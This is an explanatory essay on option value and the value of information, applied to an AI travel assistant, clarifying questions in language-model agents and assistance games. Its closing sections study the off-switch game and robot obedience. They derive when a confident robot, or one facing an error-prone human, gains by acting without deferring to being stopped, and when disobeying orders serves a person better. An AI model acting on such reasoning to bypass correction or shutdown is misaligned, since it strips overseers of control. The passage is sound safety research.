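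People who paid for an option were also more likely to use it. In the session where everyone worked under Flex, 37 per cent of those who would pay to add the lower target stopped at 20 sums, compared with 9 per cent of those who would not pay. Of those who would pay to add the higher target, 77 per cent did 50 sums, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Among the 43 people who paid for flexibility in both comparisons, 28 per cent did 20 sums, 65 per cent did 50 and 7 per cent did neither.

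Most people who would pay for the lower target therefore didn't use it in that session. They may still have valued it correctly, since an option can be worth its price even if a person uses it only sometimes.

But people chose which contracts to pay for after the session, so their paying for options they had tended to use could partly reflect a wish to repeat what they had just done. Each person also worked only one such session, so the researchers could compare groups but could not measure how much any one person's choices varied.

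Their evidence that uncertainty causes the demand for flexibility is stronger. In a second experiment, the higher target was 30 sums, 70 sums or one of the two, picked by the computer with equal probability. Workers learned the number after choosing a contract but before starting work. Of the 61 people who passed the checks, 41 per cent paid for flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23 per cent when it was 30 and 16 per cent when it was 70. These workers were uncertain about the task rather than their own tastes, but in both cases flexibility is valuable because people learn something later.

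Fear of running out of time seems unlikely to explain why people chose Flex. Workers were too slow to finish 50 sums in only 29 of 248 sessions, and only 17 per cent of the people who had experienced this paid for flexibility, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

All these people were choosing for themselves, a few minutes ahead, with a few cents at stake. People may choose differently for others, as givers did in the gift card experiments.

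### The hidden cost of an irreversible step

Environmental economists reached a similar idea by studying decisions such as whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) consider a planner who will later learn more about the land's value. If she preserves the land now, she can still develop it after learning more, but if she develops it now, she can't act on what she learns. Comparing the average benefits of the two uses leaves out the value of being able to act on that information, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

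Fixed tickets have the same hidden drawback. Suppose the assistant plans as if Ana will never know more than she does today. It would then expect her to travel on Friday, the more likely day, even with a changeable ticket, and would value that ticket at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 − 15 = 53.

| | If nobody will learn more | If Ana will know in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Friday ticket | 68 | 68 |
| Changeable ticket | 53 | 85 |

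An assistant that ignores future learning values the fixed ticket at 68 and the changeable one at 53, so it buys the fixed ticket. With learning included, the changeable ticket is worth 85. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the changeable ticket's value, 85 − 53 = 32. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as an imaginary tax that, when placed on the irreversible step, corrects the decision of someone who ignores learning. A tax of 32 on the fixed ticket lowers its value to 36, below the changeable ticket's 53, so the assistant would now choose correctly.

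The assistant's mistake is averaging too early. It finds the average value of each day's flight and takes the better one, which gives 68. It should find the best flight in each situation and then take the average, which gives 100. The second figure can never be lower than the first, because someone who learns more can always stick to the original plan. Fisher (1997) writes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author", have done it. He adds that this kind of option value does not depend on disliking risk, so Ana would gain from the changeable ticket even if she cared only about averages.

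### How it relates to the value of information

The value of information is how much better the agent's best action becomes, on average, when the agent can learn something. The best the assistant can do for Ana is 68 without learning and 85 with it, so the value of information is 17. The quasi-option value of 32 is higher by 15, the fee for the changeable ticket, because an assistant that expected to learn nothing would not have bought that ticket.

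Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, that is, the value of learning more given that one has kept the options open. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value is always greater than or equal to the ordinary value of information. Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changing when a planner can develop part of the land rather than only all or none of it.

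Flexibility can have a large quasi-option value and still not be worth buying. If the changeable ticket cost 40 more, it would be worth 60 with learning and 28 without. The quasi-option value would still be 32, but the assistant should buy the fixed ticket, which is worth 68. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible step can be the right one. They wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner must then compare with the costs as usual.

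Economists also use "option value" for slightly different quantities. In finance, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used it for the gain from being able to postpone an investment. Fisher argued that this was formally equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes the value of learning once one has preserved something from the net value of preserving it when one can learn. For Ana, the first is 32 and the second is 17, and they would be equal only if the right to change were free. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two immediate commitments, which corresponds to Ana's 17.

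Whatever the benefit is called, an agent should count it only once. The 85 already includes what Ana gains from learning, so adding an option value to it would make the changeable ticket look better than it is.

### How large the effect can be

Fisher and Hanemann used partly hypothetical numbers to calculate the option value of preserving a habitat in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Researchers had found a wild relative of corn there that grows back every year and resists several diseases. Preserving the habitat might help breeders develop a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann put the chance of any such benefit at one in four, and the expected future value of preservation at $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so developing the land now would be worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more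 than that amount.

Evidence from actual decisions is limited. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest's other benefits. Another study surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that, to decide now instead of learning more for a year, they would want compensation worth over 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. That effect is very large, but the sample was small and the questions were hypothetical.

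All these calculations assume that information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann argued in 1985 that such cases are less common in conservation, where scientists can usually study a species without building on its habitat. They also pointed out that it matters how much development is needed to learn something. If one exploratory well is enough, the argument for drilling it does not extend to developing the whole field. Similarly, an agent that does not know whether its principal will like a hotel can book one night before reserving a month.

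### When the changeable ticket is worth its price

The assistant can use the same figures to work out how unsure it must be before flexibility is worth buying. Let q be the probability of the less likely day. If the assistant commits to the more likely day, Ana loses 80 with probability q, so a fixed ticket is worth 100 − 80q. The changeable ticket is worth 85 whatever q is. It is therefore better when

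100 − 80q < 85, or q > 15/80 ≈ 0.19

Waiting is worth 75, so it is better than committing when q is above 25/80, or about 0.31.

| Probability of the less likely day | Fixed ticket | Changeable ticket | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 68 | 85 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| 0.19 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| 0.10 | 92 | 85 | 75 |

If the assistant were 90 per cent sure of Friday, it should buy the fixed ticket, even though it will sometimes be wrong. A right to change is worth its fee when the fee is less than the probability of needing the change multiplied by the loss the change would prevent. At the original probability of 0.4, the assistant could pay up to 0.4 × 80 = 32.

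That limit assumes Ana will certainly know her day in time to use the ticket. If the probability is k, the changeable ticket is worth 53 + 32k, because she gains the 32 only when she learns in time. It is better than the fixed ticket if k is above 15/32, or about 0.47. The assistant should lower k to account for the chance that Ana will forget she can change the ticket, as many people forget to spend gift cards.

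Seats can also sell out. Suppose the chance is r that the flight Ana needs is full by the time she knows which day she needs, so that she has to take the other one. Waiting is then worth 75 − 80r, which falls below 68 once r exceeds about 0.09. The changeable ticket also keeps her options open, but it depends much less on seats remaining available. It already holds a seat on Friday, so a full flight matters only if she needs Saturday. Its value is 85 − 32r, which stays above 68 until r reaches about 0.53.

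## When is a question worth the interruption?

Ana's assistant can also ask her which day she wants to fly. She would have to read the message, perhaps check her calendar, and reply while preparing for a negotiation. Suppose she values avoiding this interruption at 10, on the scale where a ticket for the right day is worth 100.

### The value of an answer

A question can help only if the answer might change what the agent does. The formula for its value of information is:

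VoI(question) = Σ (probability of an answer × expected utility of the best action after that answer) − expected utility of the best action now

The agent should ask a question only if the gain from asking outweighs the burden. If several questions pass this test, it should ask the one whose gain outweighs its burden by the most.

Suppose the airline sells only fixed tickets and Ana definitely knows her day. Her answer then raises the expected value of the ticket from 68 to 100, so the question is worth 32 and the assistant should ask. If the airline also sells the changeable ticket, which is worth 85 after its fee, the question is worth only 15, because the answer only saves Ana the fee. An agent has less reason to ask when it can keep its principal's options open with little loss.

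But Ana may not know her day yet. Let q now stand for the probability that she does. If she knows, the assistant buys the right fixed ticket, and she ends up with 100 − 10 = 90. If she doesn't, it buys the changeable ticket after all, and she ends up with 85 − 10 = 75. Asking first is therefore worth

90q + 75(1 − q) = 75 + 15q

Buying the changeable ticket without asking is worth 85, so asking first is better only when q is above 2/3.

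| Probability that Ana knows her day | Ask first | Buy the changeable ticket without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 87 | 85 |
| 2/3 | 85 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 82.5 | 85 |
| 0 | 75 | 85 |

This assumes Ana will say so if she doesn't know her day. If she says "Friday, I suppose" and the assistant buys a fixed Friday ticket, she ends up with only 68 − 10 = 58. Asking first is then worth 58 + 32q, which makes it the better choice only if q is above 0.84. The assistant can avoid much of this risk by asking whether she knows her day yet, instead of asking which day it is.

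The assistant should also consider how sure it already is. If it is 90 per cent sure of Friday, a fixed Friday ticket is worth 92. Asking first would give Ana 90 at most, so the assistant should buy the ticket without asking, even if it is certain she could answer.

### Act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is an early statement of this reasoning. Horvitz led Microsoft's work on LookOut, an assistant for the company's Outlook email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or arrange a meeting. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment. If the probability was lower, it asked first, and if it was lower still, it did nothing.

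The thresholds between these choices depend on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Suppose the utilities are:

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.7 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it is worth 0.7 + 0.3p, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p and asking is worth 0.9. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 1/6, ask when p is between 1/6 and 2/3, and open the calendar when p is above 2/3. These values assume that the interruption lowers the value of asking by 0.1. If it lowered the value by 0.2, asking would never be better than both alternatives.

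Horvitz wanted assistants to consider what the user was paying attention to, and to hold back until they would be less of a distraction. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely they were to want help, then apologised and disappeared.

LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. If a message mentioned a meeting but no clear day, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. In a calendar, keeping options open this way has almost no downside.

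### Estimating the value with a language model

LookOut only had to decide whether someone wanted help with scheduling. Users of a language-model agent may want almost anything, so nobody can list all the possibilities and their utilities in advance. Two methods from 2026 have the model estimate much of this during the conversation.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe the simpler one. At each turn the agent takes four steps:

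1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user may want, and the agent finds the best action under those probabilities.
2. The agent considers several questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. For each possible want, the model predicts how a user who had it would reply. Together with the probabilities from the first step, this shows how likely each answer is.
3. The agent adds each simulated answer to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again and finds the best action in the light of that answer.
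4. It averages the results and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on flight recommendations, online shopping and two guessing games. In one game, the agent guessed which of 100 animals the user had in mind, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the other, it chose among 15 medical diagnoses, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points.

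A common alternative is to keep asking until the model reaches a set level of confidence, but this can add questions that don't change the answer. In an animal guessing game that deducted 0.05 points for each question, the new method stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55 per cent confident, because the expected benefit of another question was no greater than the deduction. It correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent that waited for 90 per cent confidence would have asked nine more questions and made the same guess.

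After nine questions in the diagnosis game, the model was 90 per cent confident in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. With 10 points at stake, another question was still worth 0.70 points, so the new method continued to the thirteenth question, by which time it had changed its diagnosis to constipation. A single confidence threshold ignores the stakes, so it can be too strict for one task and too lax for another.

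Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This was a demanding comparison, because they compared their untuned method with the best of several confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions. However, they seem to have counted some narrow defeats as draws. In the guessing games with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40, while their method scored 14.14.

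The method did worst when the penalty for asking was high. In the guessing games with Gemini, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, never asking scored 0 and the new method scored −0.96. The agent probably overestimated what the answers would be worth. Picking the question with the highest estimated value makes this mistake more likely, because the highest of several rough estimates is often too high. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, although the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was ten times as large.

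The second method is REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built to estimate whether asking would improve an assistant's next action. It takes similar steps but can handle open-ended questions and answers. For example, someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or one of several later versions. REVOIR's belief is a set of five interpretations that it writes out for such a question, each weighted by how well it fits the conversation so far.

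REVOIR then drafts five questions it could ask, simulates the user's answer to each one under every interpretation, and estimates how good its reply would be after each answer. The user sets the penalty for asking by choosing how many words they are willing to read and write in each message. REVOIR asks its best question only if it estimates that asking would be worth more than replying immediately.

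The researchers also tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where it made breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their results and those of earlier systems on the same test were:

| System | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR with example users | 56–59% | about 2 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | about 2 |
| A model fine-tuned for the task | 43–44% | almost 10 |
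| An agent that always asked | 51–52% | 22 |
| An agent that knew the preferences | 66% | 0 |

A fine-tuned model is one that developers have trained further on examples of a particular task. REVOIR did better than the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions, and it needed no extra training. REVOIR scored 59 per cent when its examples included the preferences of the person it was serving, so its score of 56 per cent without them is a better guide to how well it would do for a new user.

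Much of REVOIR's success came from tracking each preference separately. When it instead guessed at complete sets of preferences, without examples to guide it, it satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent, about the same as a model with simple instructions. Calculating the value of a question therefore helps little if the agent has a poor idea of what the user may want.

Both methods also look only one question ahead. Suppose an agent ordering a window blind needs to know the width and the height. Neither measurement alone is enough to choose a blind, so the agent may estimate that each question is worth nothing and ask neither, even though the two answers together would be very valuable.

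### Why certainty is the wrong target

Many systems choose questions by how much they reduce the agent's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, measures the usefulness of a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ (probability × log₂ of that probability)

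Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it thinks two possibilities are equally likely. A question's information gain is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce entropy.

Suppose Ana's assistant also does not know whether she wants a window or an aisle seat, and thinks the two are equally likely. Asking about the seat would reduce its uncertainty by 1 bit, while asking about the day would reduce it by 0.97 bits, because the assistant already leans towards Friday. An assistant that aimed to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible would therefore ask about the seat. But if the wrong seat would be only 2 worse for Ana than the right one, the answer about the seat is worth 1 on average. The answer about the day is worth 15 if she knows which day she wants, even when she could have a changeable ticket.

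Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show mathematically that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's only goal is to be certain. They also built a version of REVOIR with this goal and compared it with the standard version on ambiguous questions, using a small Llama model. Standard REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions on average. The version that pursued certainty asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54. The scores are close, so the main benefit of standard REVOIR here is that it asks the user fewer questions.

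Information gain does have a practical advantage, because the agent can estimate it without knowing how much each mistake would matter. It also probably works well when most of the things the agent is unsure about are equally important. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reduces the risk of pointless questions by having the agent ask only when it also expects the answer to help it use its tools.

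In some tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what an answer is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test in which an agent has to make a plan without some facts that only the user knows. A program calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learned a particular fact. Some of these facts make no difference to the plan, so an agent that asks about them wastes the user's time, no matter how uncertain it is about them.

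### Acting first and accepting corrections

An agent can sometimes learn what a person wants by acting and seeing whether they object. Suppose the airline lets customers change a new booking for free within a day. Ana knows which day she needs, and correcting a wrong booking would reduce her payoff by 10, the same as answering a question. If the assistant asks first, her payoff is 90. If it books Friday and tells her, she has a 0.6 chance of getting 100 and a 0.4 chance of getting 90, for an average of 96.

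Acting first is better here because it interrupts Ana only when the assistant guesses wrong, while asking interrupts her every time. It would remain better as long as a correction cost her less than 25.

Whether the assistant should act first also depends on how likely Ana is to notice a mistake. If she would notice a wrong booking in time with probability n, acting first is worth 68 + 28n, which is more than 90 only if n is above about 0.79. An assistant that sends confirmations to an inbox she rarely checks should therefore ask first.

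REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating the user's corrections as well as their answers. With the small Llama model and the most generous word limits, it asked 5.6 questions on average when its first reply was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, so the user stepped in less often overall. None of the other methods reduced the total. One that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from about 4 questions to 10 questions plus 2 corrections.

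In these tests, another language model played the user. Nine people from the researchers' university judged some of the conversations, and they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. When they disagreed, the simulated user was usually stricter. Real users may therefore let more mistakes pass, and they may also be busy or stop reading.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

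Giving a capable model more time to think may not be enough for it to decide well when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, which has a setting for how much it reasons before responding. When they set it above "low", the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers to the question as they had understood it, rather than to check whether they had understood it correctly.

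All three are small, inexpensive models, and the questions were about facts, where a mistake matters little. More capable models can make the opposite mistake. In the tests for *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, most of GPT-6 Astra's errors came when it already had enough information to act. Developers therefore can't infer from a model's capability how inclined it is to ask, and they need to check for both mistakes.

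When the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reply without asking anything, it often covered several interpretations at once. For *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed five actors from five versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, these replies scored higher than those of every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. The scoring did not penalise long answers, which probably helped.

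A list like this works much like a changeable ticket, because the user can pick out what they need afterwards, though they have to spend time reading it. This is often a good choice for an agent that provides information, but an agent that has to send a payment or delete a file usually can't cover every interpretation.

### When people ask

People make similar choices in conversation. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer wants to know what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, mention only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. The researchers varied whether the customer was equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of them, and whether the bar had four drinks or eight.

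When there were eight drinks to list, people asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When there were four, being unsure made people more likely to list them all, but there was no clear evidence that it made them more likely to ask. A full list suits every customer, so there is little need to ask when the list is short.

The researchers explain this using expected regret, which is how much worse an agent's best action is, on average, than what it would do if it knew everything. This equals the value of a question that would remove all doubt. Ana's changeable ticket has an expected regret of 15, since the right fixed ticket would be worth 100 instead of 85. For the bartender, the model that best fitted people's answers gave reciting the long list a penalty of 0.32 and the short list a penalty of 0.11, where a short answer that suits the customer is worth 1. A model that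 included both uncertainty and this penalty predicted people's choices better than models that left out either one.

In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to respond to an instruction in various ways. For example, a friend might ask them to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In other situations they could make a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

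People's ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possibilities instead of one, but did not rise further when there were three. Their ratings for acting immediately fell by 26 points when there were two possibilities and by another 8 when there were three. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and that any real doubt is enough to make them consider asking.

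This pattern can still fit the rule about the value of information. Asking a friend in the same room is almost no trouble, so the question may be worth asking with two cabinets as well as with three. But when mistakes had worse consequences, ratings for asking rose by only 4.5 points, a smaller effect than the rule might suggest. The experiments did not vary how much trouble it was to ask, for example by making the friend busy or the listener afraid of looking incompetent, so they do not show how much interruptions matter to people. The participants were also only imagining what they would do.

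### When the agent can look it up

An agent can often get an answer without asking the principal. If Ana's calendar shows a dinner at home on Friday evening, the assistant may learn almost as much from the calendar as from asking her. The value of a question is therefore what its answer adds to the information the agent can find more easily elsewhere.

Li and colleagues found that most of the missing information in customer-service tasks was about the world, not the user. They also measured what happens when an agent can only ask questions or only look things up. In one example, a customer wanted to move to a "later" flight. An agent that only asked questions found out what the customer meant, but also asked for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that only checked the records found the booking and the available flights, but guessed what "later" meant and booked the wrong flight.

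| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither method added | 17.4% |
| Look things up | 22.9% |
| Ask the user | 25.2% |
| Both | 28.2% |

These rates are low partly because the agent used a small model. With a stronger model, adding both methods raised the success rate from 37 to 48 per cent. The benefit of asking varied by task. On 50 airline tasks, the agent that only looked things up did about as well as the one that could also ask.

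Their system asks the user first when it is unsure about the goal, because the goal may determine what it needs to look up. This order makes sense when looking things up takes a lot of work, but Ana's assistant should check for seats before it asks her anything. If Saturday's flight is full and she has to travel on one of the two days, the assistant will buy a Friday ticket whatever she says, so the question has no value.

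### When people describe their preferences badly

The calculation so far assumes that Ana is right when she says she knows her day. If the day she named turned out to be wrong one time in ten, following her answer would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 10 = 82. The assistant would do better to buy the changeable ticket, worth 85, without asking.

People can also give instructions that are accurate but incomplete. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

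One study tested whether an AI model learns more from what people say they want or from what they choose. 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar cases. Some of their bonus payments depended on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write helpful instructions. Later they made 13 new choices themselves.

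Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 65 per cent of the new choices with no information about the person, 71 per cent from the person's instructions and 74 per cent from their earlier choices. Just two earlier choices could be as useful as the instructions, provided neither was between lotteries where one was obviously better.

The problem seems to be that people find their preferences hard to describe, not that words can't express them. When Claude itself wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, a second copy of Claude that saw only those instructions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as the ones people wrote.

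The agent given a person's earlier choices made more accurate predictions for 46 per cent of people, and the agent given written instructions did so for 28 per cent. The two were equally accurate for the rest. People were poor judges of which agent worked better for them. Among those whose two agents differed in accuracy, only 56 per cent picked the more accurate one to choose for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

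An agent with both kinds of information must also decide what to do when they conflict. In these cases, Claude's predictions matched the written instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5.4. Following the instructions may be right even when it makes predictions less accurate, because someone who always books late flights and regrets it may want the agent to help them break the habit.

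The difference between 71 and 74 per cent is small, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Ana's earlier trips would be much less useful if this negotiation were unlike anything she had done before. The experiment also compared past choices with instructions people wrote on their own, not with answers to well-chosen questions.

Questions can still add a lot to what an agent learns from past choices. In Dong and colleagues' flight test, the agent saw five earlier choices by a simulated traveller and had to recommend one of three new flights. With GPT-4.1, its recommendations scored 0.17 on average when it asked nothing and 0.36 when it used the value of information to decide what to ask. It asked about 1.5 questions per traveller, and an agent that always asked four scored no higher.

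## Does uncertainty about a person's goals make an agent wait for that person?

When Ana's assistant is unsure which day she needs, it can do better by letting her decide. Some AI researchers hoped to base a safety measure on this reasoning. If a machine is designed to do what a person wants and to allow for the possibility that it may have misunderstood her, it has a reason to let her correct it or even switch it off. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) wrote that machines designed this way "behave cautiously and defer to humans". Whether they actually do so depends on how good the person's judgement is and how sure the machine becomes of its own.

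### A game with one shared goal

The usual model is the assistance game, and its best-known version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot act in the same environment over a series of steps. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ, a number or set of numbers describing what the human wants. At the start, only the human knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each value.

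A robot that shares a person's reward tries to get her what she wants, rather than wanting the same things for itself. If it watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee. In an assistance game, the robot serves the person imperfectly only because it lacks information, whereas in economic models of employment, the employee also has their own aims, so the employer has to design incentives.

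In one example, the robot helps make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot thinks every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it learns nothing more, making 90 of either item has an expected value of 45, while making 50 of each has a value of 50, so it should make both.

Now suppose the human makes two items while the robot watches. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If she makes two staples, the remaining values of θ average 1/6, so 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. The robot's output is worth an average of (75 + 50 + 75)/3, or about 66.7, over the three cases. A robot that knew θ exactly would average 67.8, so the robot learns almost everything it needs from watching her make two items.

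The human also has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot what she wants. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to her and making one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 45.9, and if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by making one of each, even though her own action is worth 0.02 less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that in the best joint strategy she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. In their simulations of a navigation task, the robot also estimated the goal better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply did the task well.

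*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an agent should learn from a person's action depends on that person's whole strategy. If Ana always objects to late flights, her silence about one suggests that she accepts it, but if she rarely reads her messages, her silence means very little.

Early work on assistance games used at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning methods for a human and an assistant who play such a game repeatedly. Assistance games are therefore no longer limited to toy problems, but they still assume that the person knows her goal.

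### Working before the answer arrives

Rohin Shah and colleagues give a kitchen example in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). A robot has to make a pie but does not know which one the person wants, and she is out, so the robot cannot ask her. Every pie needs a crust, so the robot makes the crust and asks about the filling when she is back.

In an assistance game, the robot plans its learning and acting together, so it can start on one step now and let the next depend on an answer it has not yet received. A system that finishes learning what someone wants before it starts work has to wait for that person or guess.

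Suppose the person will be back in 40 minutes, the crust takes 30 minutes, and filling and baking the pie take another 60. A robot that does nothing until she returns finishes after 130 minutes. One that guesses the filling finishes after 90, perhaps with the wrong pie. One that makes the crust and then waits to ask her about the filling finishes after 100 minutes with the right pie, only 10 minutes later than the robot that guesses.

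Making the crust is still a commitment, because the flour is wasted if she wants soup. The robot can safely start only on steps that suit everything she is likely to want. Ana's assistant can likewise look up fares for both days and fill in her passport details before it knows when she will fly.

The robot in the office is also unsure what the human wants, but it makes 50 of each item instead of waiting. Once the human has finished her demonstration, the robot will learn nothing more, so it acts on the average of what it believes.

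### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models whether a robot would let a human stop it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game and its limits. In the game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know. It can act immediately, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human's response. If the human rejects the proposal, which amounts to switching the robot off, the result is also worth 0.

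Suppose she approves the action whenever U is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise. Deferring then gives her the better of U and 0 in every case. Writing E for the average over the robot's belief, the main result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so the expected value of deferring is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

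Like Ana's changeable ticket, deferring helps because the choice can depend on what the person turns out to want. When acting looks better than doing nothing, the gain from deferring is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is, which here is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the game, uses the example of a robot that may book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. In Neth's version, the robot is much more confident that she will like it.

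| Robot's belief about the action's value | Act now | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −10 with probability 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Anything from −40 to 60, equally likely | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Anything from −10 to 90, equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row the robot is 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, yet it still gains by deferring. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

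But if answering makes Alice worse off by 1, that outweighs the gain of 0.5, and the robot should book without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), prove that when messages reduce the payoff, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the agent for messages. That would preserve deference, but the agent would ignore a real burden and might ask about everything.

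### When the person makes mistakes

The result also depends on the human judging correctly. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example with values of +10 and −10, deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so deferring is worse once e is above 0.4.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, where p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure should defer only if the person is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

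This may make deference look more fragile than it is, because people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one model that Benavoli and colleagues use, a person chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value but rarely picks a much worse one, so her mistakes lose less than 10 each on average.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied when a robot serves a person less well by obeying her. A robot that carries out every order can't serve her any better than her orders do. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that treats her orders as evidence of what she wants can do better. For example, if she has rejected noisy hotels on ten trips and now approves one after misreading its description, the robot could point out the noise instead of booking.

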